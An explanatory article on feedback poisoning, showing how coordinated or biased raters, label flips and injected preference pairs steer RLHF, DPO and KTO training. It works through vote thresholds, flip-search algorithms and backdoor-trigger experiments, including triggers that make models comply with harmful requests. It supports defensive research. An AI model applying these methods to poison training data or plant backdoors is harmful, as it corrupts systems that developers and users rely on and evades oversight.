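# Feedback poisoning: how coordinated or biased raters can steer AI systems that learn from ratings and preference data

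## What is feedback poisoning, and how do ratings change a model?

Feedback poisoning means deliberately giving or altering feedback so that training moves an AI model towards a result the attacker wants. The models involved are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Developers then train it further on people's judgments of its answers, partly because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. A rater is anyone whose judgment is used in that training, whether a paid annotator following written guidelines or a user who taps a thumbs-up.

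This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it works as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Feedback changes those probabilities. Attacks are possible because a false judgment looks the same in the data as a sincere one.

### From a click to a training record

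ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers to the same query and asks which is better. According to *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), each choice produces a record containing the prompt, the two answers, and a label of one or zero that shows which answer won. This record is called a preference pair. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down produces a shorter record, with the prompt, one answer, and a plus or minus sign.

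Users know their own questions better than any hired annotator does, but nobody checks their ratings. A company can check annotators by giving them test questions with known answers or by asking for the same judgment twice. Cai and Li point out that neither method suits ordinary users, because the platform doesn't choose what they ask.

When a user rates an answer, the company usually stores more than the rating. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company keeps the entire related conversation for up to five years after a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and may train models on it. OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even when the person rating an answer has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

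*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta then trained its Meta AI chatbot using hearts, which users leave by pressing and holding an answer. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The team built a dataset of one million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the answer, and whether it got a heart. They raised the share of hearted answers to 10%, so each heart had far more weight in the training data than in the original traffic. They did little filtering and kept adversarial examples, relying on a separate safety score to limit bad effects. They trained a model on this data to predict hearts, then used its predictions as one of three scores, alongside helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them.

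Not every company trains on clicks so directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), another account of a Meta system, reports that models trained on user signals were too easy to game as a direct training target, so engineers used their scores only to help rank candidate answers. By contrast, *Real-time RL for Composer*, from the coding company Cursor, describes turning user interactions into training signals and producing a new version of its model every five hours.

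Whatever the schedule, the last step works the same way. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's explanation of the flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, describes prompting the model, rating its responses with a set of reward signals, and updating it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

### How the records change the probabilities

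Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives a 50% chance, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the chance.

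The older route to a trained policy has two stages, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing a shortcut. In the first stage, developers fit a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score. They adjust it to make −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) as small as possible across all the preference pairs, which pushes the preferred answers' scores above the rejected ones'. In the second stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training maximizes

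average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the policy and π₀ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is only accurate on answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty limits the distance travelled but has no bearing on the direction, so it restrains a poisoned reward model and a sound one alike.

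Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that any policy already implies a reward for each answer, namely β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer is under the policy than under the reference. Putting that into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

−log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

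Training on each pair makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the update is stronger when the policy's current ranking disagrees with the label. A flipped label can therefore change the policy more than an honest one. Suppose the policy's implied rewards already give the better answer a 90% chance of winning. An honest label then has a weight of only 0.1, because there is little left to correct, while a flipped label has a weight of 0.9 in the opposite direction.

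The two weights always add up to one. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use this in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* to prove that, for a simplified class of policies, flipping a given label shifts the training gradient by the same amount at every point in training. The gradient is the direction and size of the next adjustment to the model. In full neural networks, the shift generally depends on the model's current state, which makes an attack harder to plan.

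Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO, works from single answers marked good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derived it from a theory of how people weigh gains and losses. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, use it in a compact form:

1 − σ(f × β × (log[π(answer)/π₀(answer)] − z))

The rating f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term z is the policy's overall drift from the reference, measured by the same divergence as before. A thumbs-up lowers the loss only if the answer's probability rises more than this drift would explain.

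Two features of KTO affect how much one rating can change a model. First, developers often give extra weight to whichever rating is rarer. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest counting each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times as heavily. Second, KTO nearly ignores any example whose implied reward is already extreme, meaning that training has made the answer far more or far less probable than it was under the reference policy. A false thumbs-up may therefore have little effect on an answer that other ratings have already made much less probable. So may a sincere one, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO can ignore difficult examples it needed to learn from. An answer that was already rare under the reference policy still starts with an implied reward of zero, where a rating has the most effect.

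### The same ten ratings in two systems

Suppose ten raters compare answers A and B to one prompt, and seven choose A. A reward model fits these labels best when it predicts a 70% chance of A winning, which requires a reward gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Under the penalized objective, the best policy weights each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β). If the reference gave A and B equal probabilities, the odds of A over B become (7/3) raised to the power 1/β. With β at 1, the policy matches the vote, giving A 70% of the probability the two answers share. With β at 0.1, it gives A 99.98%. DPO produces the same policy when trained to its optimum.

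Ethayarajh and colleagues convert each comparison into a thumbs-up for the winner and a thumbs-down for the loser, so that a thumbs-up system can use the same ratings. Answer A gets seven thumbs-up and three thumbs-down, and B gets the reverse. If both kinds of rating have equal weight, opposing ratings cancel in the KTO loss, leaving a net push of four ratings towards A and four away from B. The reward model stops changing once its prediction matches the 70–30 split. The KTO push weakens as the policy moves, but it continues to favour A for as long as A has more thumbs-up than thumbs-down.

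| Labels for A and B | Reward gap | A's share, β = 1 | A's share, β = 0.1 | Net thumbs for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–3, all honest | 0.85 | 70% | 99.98% | +4 |
| 7–4, one label for B added | 0.56 | 64% | 99.6% | +3 |
| 6–4, one label flipped | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | +2 |
| 5–5, two labels flipped | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 4–6, three labels flipped | −0.41 | 40% | 2% | −2 |

Flipping a label removes it from one side and adds it to the other, so it changes the margin by two, while adding a label changes it by one. An attacker therefore needs two flips to produce a tie, or four added labels. The β = 0.1 column is the more worrying one because the first flip barely changes the policy's behaviour, but the third almost completely reverses it. A developer who watched only the model's answers could get very little warning.

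The result also depends on the model's starting point. If the reference policy made B nine times as probable as A, then with β at 1 the honest 7–3 vote would raise A's share only to about 21%, even though A has the higher reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved a general version of this result and consider it an advantage of KTO that its update still moves towards the majority's choice. They also warn that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. Nor does it protect against a coalition, meaning raters who coordinate or one person with several accounts, that supplies the majority on a prompt few others have rated.

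The table simplifies real training. One network answers every prompt, so ten ratings on one question also shift the answers to similar questions, and thousands of other ratings change the same network. How far a coalition of a given size can move the result depends on how these effects combine.

### What pooling discards

A reward model trained on the ten labels learns only from the 7–3 split. The three votes for B could come from three strangers or from one person with three accounts, and the model would learn the same thing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. Its main example is the rater's identity, which is missing because developers combine the data anonymously. The labels also omit strength of feeling, since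 a mild preference and a strong one are each recorded as a single label.

Training can also hide disagreement among raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a common practice in which developers train reward models to predict the majority label and often remove or downweight items that raters disagreed about. The resulting score doesn't show whether the judgment was close, and there is often little information about the raters to check it against. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

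One exception is MultiPref, a public dataset that keeps an identifier for each of its 227 annotators. *RE-PO* (2025) used these identifiers to estimate how reliable each annotator was. With user feedback, companies have a privacy reason to remove identifiers. Anthropic removes the link between a rating and the user's ID before using the feedback, and OpenAI, in the March 2026 version of *How your data is used to improve model performance*, reports taking steps to reduce personal information in its training data. These practices are good for users, but nobody can tell from a training set with no stable marker for each rater that the same forty accounts always vote together. A company that wants to look for such patterns has to do so before it removes the identifiers, or replace them with pseudonyms.

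### Five ways feedback can mislead

Some misleading feedback is simply error. A careless rater controls only their own label and isn't aiming for any result. Cai and Li model carelessness with an attentiveness level η between 0 and 1. If a share p of careful people would prefer answer A, the rater picks A with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), so a rater with η = 0 picks at random. If p is 70% and everyone is half attentive, A gets 60% of the labels on average, the same damage as one flip in the table. More carelessness moves the split closer to even but doesn't reverse it, which is the main difference from an attack. Mistakes that lean one way, such as a habit of picking the longer answer, don't average out. Careless raters aren't lying, but their labels may not reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* draws on survey research in which people routinely answered questions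 on which they had no opinion.

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker reverses which answer is marked as better in existing preference pairs, but can't write prompts or answers, and the dataset stays the same size. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) traces the opportunity for this attack to how annotation work is divided. Some annotators write example answers for the policy to imitate, while those who work on RLHF only judge answers they are given. A dishonest annotator can flip the labels in their own queue, and an intruder with access to the stored file can flip anyone's. These flips differ from random noise because the attacker chooses which pairs to flip. Yang and colleagues treat the attack as a search for the smallest set of pairs whose flipped labels would together steer training to a chosen policy. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under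 Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also distinguishes random noise from adversarial flips, and proposes training methods for when an attacker can flip only a limited number of labels.

With data injection, the attacker adds new records, choosing the prompt, both answers and the label. The label can be accurate: an attacker could pair a good answer that praises a certain brand with a poor one that doesn't, and correctly mark the good one as better. The deception is in presenting examples written for the attack as ordinary feedback. A chatbot user has only part of this control because, as Hilel and colleagues stress, the user chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer.

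Strategic exaggeration comes from people who do hold the view they are promoting, but who misreport some of their own ratings to exploit the way training combines them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on evenly sampled pairs ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. Suppose six raters rank three answers B, A, C, and four rank them A, B, C. Answer B wins 60% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 80%, while A averages 70%. Now suppose the four who favour A still rate it first, but falsely say that C is better than B. B's average drops to 60% and A comes out on top, although six of the ten raters prefer B.

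Truthful feedback can mislead a model when the people giving it are unlike the people the model serves. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from well-off families. Most of them honestly say they don't want to read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps the majority little and greatly harms the students who need them. If nobody arranged the imbalance, this is bias and not poisoning. A campaign that recruits only like-minded people and asks them to rate honestly is harder to classify, because every label is true but somebody chose the raters to get a result. A filter that looks for false labels would not detect it.

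All five differ from planting false text on the web, where an attacker publishes pages in the hope that a developer collects them for the early, word-predicting stage of training, or that a chatbot with a search tool reads them while answering. That attacker writes the content but has no say in which answers training rewards. A chatbot user who poisons ratings influences those rewards by rating answers that the model wrote. A developer cleaning web data can examine the text and where it came from, but with ratings, the text may be harmless and the only trace of an attack may be the pattern of who approved of what. The two kinds of attack can overlap, because a rating can carry the user's prompt into the training data, and the prompt can contain any false claim.

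## How much can a small coordinated group shift what is learned?

Start with one prompt and two possible answers, A and B. Suppose a share p of honest raters prefers A, and a coalition that casts a share c of all the votes always chooses B. Honest raters cast the remaining 1 − c, so A's share of the total is p(1 − c). B overtakes A when that figure falls below one half, which happens when

c > 1 − 1/(2p)

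If 55% of honest raters prefer A, the coalition needs about 9% of all votes to cancel out that majority, compared with 37.5% if 80% prefer A. There is therefore no single poisoning share (the fraction of the feedback that an attacker controls) at which preference data stops being safe. An attacker who wants a chatbot to recommend one decent brand over another probably faces a much smaller honest majority than one who wants it to get a sum wrong.

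An intruder who can edit the stored labels needs even fewer of them, because they can flip only the votes for A. If a share p of the labels favors A, flipping p − 1/2 of all labels is enough for a tie. That is 5% of the labels when p is 55% and 30% when p is 80%.

Careless raters also make an attack easier. In the earlier example, half-attentive raters turned a 70% preference for A into a 60% vote, which cuts the share a coalition needs from about 29% to 17%.

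### Choosing where to vote

These thresholds apply to the votes on one question, and a coalition may be able to concentrate its votes on one topic. Suppose its members cast 1% of all votes, all on a topic that gets 5% of honest votes. Out of every 10,000 votes, 100 come from the coalition and 495 come from honest raters on the same topic. The coalition casts about 17% of the votes there, enough to overturn an honest majority of up to 60%. On a topic that gets only 1% of honest votes, the same coalition would cast just over half the votes and could win even if every honest rater disagreed with it.

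Whether a coalition can concentrate its votes like this depends on who picks the questions. Chatbot users write their own prompts, so they can target any topic. Paid annotators usually judge whatever appears in their queue, so a dishonest group doing 1% of the annotation work would have roughly 1% of the votes on each topic, even if it wanted to influence only one.

A group's influence also depends on which votes the company counts. Users of Meta's chatbot left hearts on only about 0.1% of its messages. A group that received one in every 100,000 messages and left a heart on each would supply about 1% of the hearts.

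### How training magnifies a narrow margin

A shift in votes can produce a much larger shift in what the model does. As in the ten-rating example, the size of the effect depends on β, the price of moving away from the reference policy. If the reference policy is indifferent between the two answers and A has a share s of the votes, the trained policy's odds of A over B are

(s / (1 − s)) raised to the power 1/β

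On the question where 55% of honest raters prefer A, a policy trained with β = 0.1 gives A a probability of about 88% if there is no attack. A coalition with 10% of the votes reduces A's vote share to 49.5%, and the policy's probability of A falls to 45%. A drop of 5.5 points in vote share therefore lowers the policy's probability of A by 43 points. Near an even split, each point of vote share changes that probability by about 1/β points, or ten here.

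| Honest raters who prefer A | Coalition's share of votes for a tie | Share of labels an intruder must flip for a tie | Policy's probability of A, no attack | Policy's probability of A, 10% coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9% | 5% | 88% | 45% |
| 60% | 17% | 10% | 98% | 83% |
| 70% | 29% | 20% | 99.98% | 99.5% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 30% | over 99.99% | 99.99% |

(The last two columns assume β = 0.1 and an indifferent reference policy.)

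The same 10% coalition changes the model's main answer in the top row and has almost no visible effect in the bottom one.

The reference policy can make an attack harder. Suppose it already gave A a 90% probability. At β = 0.1, a coalition would have to push A's vote share down to about 44.5% to bring the trained policy to an even split. That would take 19% of the votes instead of 9%. At β = 1, it would take 82%. A strong penalty therefore helps preserve the model's existing behavior, whether good or bad.

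### What the one-pair model assumes

The calculation so far assumes that honest raters vote independently and that there are enough of them for luck not to matter. If only 11 honest raters judge a question and each has a 55% chance of choosing A, B wins the honest vote about 37% of the time. On an obscure question with few raters, B may therefore win without any votes from a coalition.

The model also assumes that training reaches its optimum, that only two answers are possible, and that the learned reward for one pair does not affect any other. The last assumption is the least realistic, because a single network scores every prompt. Honest votes on similar questions counteract a coalition's votes, so capturing one answer may take more votes than the formula suggests. The coalition's influence also spreads to other questions. If its members reward answers about running shoes that praise a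 certain brand, the AI system may start to praise that brand when people ask about hiking boots, even though no member rated an answer about boots.

### When there are more than two answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, or average win rate. If there is a third answer, raters can therefore help A rank above B through their votes on comparisons with that answer, without changing any votes between A and B.

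The reason is that, leaving aside a small penalty on large rewards, a reward model fits its data best when each answer's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. An answer with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs sampled evenly from all the answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. In a small synthetic test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model's learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average benefit to the raters.

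An answer's total includes its wins over every opponent, so a label comparing B with C can decide whether A ranks above B. In the earlier example, where six of ten raters preferred B to A, the other four put A on top by falsely ranking C above B, though three of them would have been enough.

Even fewer dishonest raters are needed when there are more weak answers to lie about. Suppose all ten raters agree that several answers are worse than both A and B, and B leads A by 60% to 40%. If a share f of the raters falsely places B below m of those weak answers, A comes out ahead whenever m × f is greater than 0.2, the size of B's lead. With three weak answers, one dishonest rater in ten is enough. That rater already prefers A and has honestly said so, and could do nothing more to help A if A and B were the only answers, but can do so by lying about the other pairs. Strategyproof rules, under which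 no rater can gain by misreporting a preference, are an attempt to remove this incentive.

An attacker who controls which answers raters compare may not need any false labels. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the Borda count, which ranks options by their average win rate against the others, is vulnerable to clones, meaning near-copies of an existing option that change which option wins. Suppose six of ten raters prefer B to A, and someone adds A′, a slightly worse version of A. The six honestly rank the answers B, A, A′, and the other four rank them A, A′, B. B wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. A wins 40% against B and 100% against A′, so it averages 70% and takes first place, even though most raters still prefer B to either version of A.

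It's unclear how much of this carries over to deployed systems. Many of them show a rater only two answers to each prompt, so there is no third answer to misrank. Chatbot users also don't choose which answers are offered for comparison. An and Du repeat a warning from the researchers Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous range of related answers and changes as feedback comes in. Voting theorems show that an incentive to misreport can exist, but not how large the effect would be in a trained chatbot.

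### An attack as a sum of vectors

The Borda result assumes that each answer's score can change independently. Yang and colleagues drop that assumption by studying DPO on log-linear policies, a simplified class in which prompts affect one another. A log-linear policy represents each prompt-answer pair as a fixed list of numbers, the feature vector ψ, and learns a weight for each feature. The probability of an answer is proportional to exp(ψ·θ), where θ is the list of weights. This is much like training only the last layer of a neural network. Two prompts influence each other to the extent that their features overlap.

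In this setting, the fixed shift that a flipped label causes in the gradient is

v = β × (ψ(preferred answer) − ψ(rejected answer))

where the preferred answer is the one that the honest label favoured. The weights θ don't appear in the formula, so an attacker who knows the features can work out the effect of every possible flip before training begins.

Training settles where the gradient is zero. At the policy the attacker wants, the honest data produce a nonzero gradient, which Yang and colleagues write as g†, and this pulls training away from that policy. The attacker has to find a set of label flips whose vectors add up to −g†, so that the total gradient there is zero.

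Of the ten ratings in the previous section, seven favour answer A and three favour answer B. Suppose A has the feature 1, B has the feature −1, and the reference policy is indifferent between them. This example leaves out the mild penalty that Yang and colleagues place on the weights. If the attacker's target is an even split, the gradient from the honest ratings at that point is −4β. Flipping one vote from A to B adds 2β, so two flips cancel the gradient, the same number that produced a tie when the votes were simply counted.

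This way of setting up the problem also gives a minimum cost. Yang and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than 1, so no flip can contribute a vector longer than 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

‖g†‖ / (2β)

flips, where ‖g†‖ is the length of g†. An attacker who can accept missing the target by a small amount subtracts that tolerance from ‖g†‖ first. In the ten-rating example the formula gives 4β/2β, or two flips, which is exactly right. Usually the true number is higher, because flips that point in different directions partly cancel one another.

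The formula is compatible with the one-pair amplification example, in which a smaller β made a coalition's votes more powerful. Yang and colleagues note that a smaller β weakens each flip, so cancelling a given g† may take more flips. But g† also depends on β. The gradient of every honest label contains the same factor of β, so a smaller β also weakens the pull that the attacker has to cancel. In the ten-rating example, β drops out altogether.

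The loss is a sum over all the ratings, so doubling the dataset with more ratings of the same kind doubles both g† and the minimum number of flips. The minimum share of labels the attacker must flip stays the same. Ratings whose features don't overlap with the change the attacker wants add nothing to g†, so they offer no protection. This is the concentration effect again, in a model where topics can partly overlap.

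Yang and colleagues also found conditions under which no attack with K flips can reach the target exactly. One of them is

‖g†‖² > B² × (K + μK(K − 1))

Here B is the length of the longest flip vector, and μ measures how closely the two most similar flip vectors line up, from 0 for right angles to 1 for the same or opposite directions. If g† is ten times as long as the longest flip vector, the attacker needs at least 100 flips when all the flip vectors are at right angles to one another, but the minimum falls to 10 when they can all point the same way. A dataset full of near-duplicate comparisons is therefore easier to attack than a varied one of the same size. A dataset that meets the condition is safe from K flips, but one that fails it may be safe too.

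### Can an attacker find the right flips?

Yang and colleagues point out that even deciding whether any set of flips gets close enough to the target is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The exact version of the problem with a single feature amounts to choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total, and when there are hundreds of features, the same set of flips must give the right total for every one.

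That difficulty gives a developer little protection, because it concerns the worst cases, and an attacker needs a workable answer in only one case. Yang and colleagues built two methods for finding such an answer. The first uses lattice reduction, a technique for finding short combinations of vectors, to look for the smallest set of flips, but it becomes slow as the number of pairs grows. The second is a greedy method that, at each step, flips the label whose vector lines up best with what remains to be cancelled. It stops when the gap is small enough or its budget runs out.

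They tested both methods on Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset of preference pairs. They took 20,000 pairs and used DistilBERT, a small language model they did not train further, to turn each prompt and answer into features. They then trained a log-linear policy on those features and computed the effect of flipping each label. The slower method searched for 7 flips among 50 pairs, and the greedy method searched for 10 flips among 401.

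Both methods found all seven flips in a 50-pair case, the lattice method in about 0.7 seconds and the greedy method in about 0.14 milliseconds. Retraining on the altered labels moved the policy about 0.224 from the honest one, on a measure that adds up differences in probability. The policies that the two methods produced in the main tests were only about 0.012 from the intended target. On the larger task, the greedy method did better with a varied selection of pairs than with a random one. Varied pairs make it easier to identify the right flips, but they also limit what a given number of flips can achieve.

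In each trial, Yang and colleagues first picked labels to flip at random, then defined the target as the policy those flips would produce. This guaranteed that a successful attack existed, and they tested whether the algorithms could find it. A real attacker starts with a goal and may find that no available set of flips achieves it, so these results don't show that 7 flips in 50, or 10 in 401, would get an attacker something they want.

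When Yang and colleagues used poor settings for the lattice method, it missed many of the chosen flips, yet the retrained policy ended up almost as close to the target. They attribute this to the small number of training pairs, which lets different sets of flips produce similar policies. If the same holds for larger datasets, an attacker wouldn't need to find one particular set.

### Adding new pairs

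Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) studied data injection in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, asking how many new preference pairs an attacker must add to bring a model within a set distance of a chosen policy. They assume an extremely well-equipped attacker who knows the honest dataset, the reference policy and the training method. For any prompt and answer, this attacker can also write a second answer that differs from the first in any chosen features.

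For RLHF with a linear reward model and one answer per prompt, Nika and colleagues proved that the attacker never needs more than about

(λ‖ω†‖² + 2n‖ω†‖) / 0.28

new pairs. Here n is the number of honest pairs, ω† is a set of reward weights that would produce the target policy, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If ω† has length 1 and the honest dataset is large, this comes to about seven poisoned pairs for every honest one. The attack behind the formula consists of many copies of a single pair. A developer could remove exact duplicates, but reworded versions with similar features would have much the same effect.

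This work proves that adding a number of pairs proportional to the size of the original dataset is always enough for an attacker. Yang and colleagues describe it as showing that the attacker needs that many, but the proof leaves open whether far fewer would do. Nika and colleagues did prove a minimum for DPO, but their formula subtracts the number of honest pairs, so the minimum gets smaller as the dataset grows. They acknowledge that it gives a developer no information once it drops below zero. They could match the minimum with an equal maximum only for an attacker who supplies the entire dataset.

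In the one-pair model, the number of votes a coalition needs grows in proportion to the number of honest votes, but only those on the question under attack. To tie a 55–45 split among n honest raters, a coalition has to add n/10 votes. A million extra ratings on unrelated topics would not change n. A large dataset therefore protects common questions well but may protect rare ones very little.

Nika and colleagues also found that the further the target policy lies from the reference policy, the more poisoned pairs an attack on DPO needs relative to one on RLHF, which suggests that DPO stays closer to its starting point under attack. Their comparison divides the minimum for DPO by the maximum for RLHF, so it fails whenever the minimum does. It is informative only when the honest dataset is small or the target is very far from the reference, and they argue that the target is often that far away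 in practice.

### What log-linear policies leave out

Yang and colleagues worked out what changes when the policy is a neural network, such as a language model, that learns its own features instead of using fixed ones as a log-linear policy does. The effect of a flip then depends on the network's current weights, so flip vectors computed at the target are valid only there. Flips that cancel the gradient at the target may still not bring training to it, because a neural network has many points where the gradient is zero. Getting the gradient close to zero no longer guarantees a policy close to the target either. The attacker would also have to compute a separate gradient through the network for every pair they considered flipping.

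Yang and colleagues showed that the fixed-vector result also holds for a linear reward model, but in RLHF, developers then use that model's scores to train a policy. How an error in the scores changes the policy depends on the training algorithm, the penalty and the kind of network. Nika and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their attacks are feasible beyond linear rewards and log-linear policies.

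Both papers also assume an attacker who knows far more than a group of chatbot users would. Such a group can't see the features, the other ratings or the company's settings, so it would probably waste many of its votes.

Still, these differences don't all favour the developer. A network that learns its own features can also learn to treat a rare phrase as a separate topic. If honest raters never use that phrase, a coalition supplies every rating that involves it. Only experiments on real language models can show how few ratings the coalition would need to shift what the network learns about that phrase.

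## What happens when preference labels are poisoned in experiments?

To test feedback poisoning on a real language model, researchers alter a known share of a public set of preference pairs, then compare a model trained on the altered set with one trained on the original. The researchers act as an attacker who can edit the stored dataset, which is more access than most raters have.

Many of the attacks use a trigger, a word or phrase that the attacker adds to the poisoned prompts. The trained model misbehaves only when a prompt contains the trigger. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Honest raters never use the trigger, so their labels don't outnumber the attacker's on prompts that contain it.

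### The attacks of 2023 and 2024

In *RLHFPoison*, one of the first studies, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model write longer answers. Length is easy to measure, and longer answers cost users more when a company charges by length. The researchers started from LLaMA-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and a public dataset of 330,000 preference pairs labelled for harmlessness. Their method, RankPoison, flipped 5% of the labels, all on pairs where the label favoured the shorter answer. It prioritized pairs with a large difference in length and avoided the flips most damaging to the model's safety. They trained a reward model on the poisoned data, then used it to train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in the second stage of RLHF.

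The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (word fragments). An automatic classifier classified 9.9% of the answers as harmful, up from 7.4%. GPT-4 rated the poisoned model more helpful on 18% of test questions and the clean model on 12%, with ties on the rest. A developer who checked only safety and helpfulness might have noticed very little. When used to target exclamation marks, the same method raised their rate from 1.7% to 76%. But at a poisoning share of 1%, the answers didn't get longer, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the attack needs at least 3%.

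In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) had the more dangerous goal of planting a trigger that would make a model comply with any harmful request. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and about 42,500 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the less harmful answer in each pair. They added the trigger to the prompt and flipped the label for a random sample of these pairs.

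The smaller reward model, when trained on clean data, scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the training pairs (212 pairs) cut that accuracy to 42.5% on prompts with the trigger, and poisoning 5% cut it to 28%. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy stayed near 74% even when 10% of the pairs were poisoned. The policy was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. After PPO, the backdoor appeared only when 5% of the pairs were poisoned, a share that Rando and Tramèr describe as possibly impractical for a real attacker. Poisoning 3% was enough only if they also doubled the PPO training or limited the attack to one harmful topic.

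Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, injected new data instead of flipping labels. They wanted a model to mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, favourably or unfavourably without a trigger. They had another language model rewrite good answers to include the target, and marked most of these as better than an answer that human raters had rejected. In one test they added 3,500 pairs to a dataset of 349,000 (1%), and in another they added 2,000 to a dataset of 44,000 (4.6%). They also used the rewritten answers in supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model imitates example answers.

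Their policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters. It wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the policy learned to imitate it. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset, where success meant that the share of answers mentioning the target in the intended tone trended upward and reached at least 10%. For favourable mentions, 10 of 12 combinations reached 95% or more. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and five combinations ended at 3% or less. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the attack. A real attacker would want a weaker effect, or one confined to certain prompts, because users would notice a chatbot that praised Coca Cola in nearly every answer.

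Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tried the harmful-request attack on DPO, using the same Anthropic pairs and three models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. With a trigger and randomly chosen flips, the attack required poisoning 4–5% of the data, much as it had with PPO, but 0.5% had a marked effect when the flips were carefully chosen. Making a model more harmful in general, without a trigger, required flipping 25% of the labels even when they were carefully chosen. This was about as effective as flipping 50% at random, which removes any overall preference from the data.

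*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), the broadest comparison of these years, tested two kinds of attack on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. The first attack edited 3% of the pairs in an Anthropic dataset so that the preferred answer mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and added a trigger to the prompt. Averaged over the four targets, mentions in response to the trigger rose by 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and 82 in the least resistant. The second attack flipped labels on 5% of another dataset to make models worse in one respect when the trigger was present. Automatic scores for helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, while those for honesty fell by at most 12.

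Without the trigger, most of the poisoned models stayed within two points of the clean ones, although Llama-2-13B differed by seven points on average in the first test. With the trigger, the side effects could be large. The clean Qwen-1.5-14B beat the dataset's preferred answers on helpfulness 58% of the time, while the poisoned versions did so between 26% and 51% of the time, so the poisoning did more than add a name to otherwise good answers.

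### How the effect grows with the poisoning share

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning share from 0.01% to 5%. They found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises roughly in a straight line with the share, and took this as a warning that a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. Their own formula suggests something different. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, it is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

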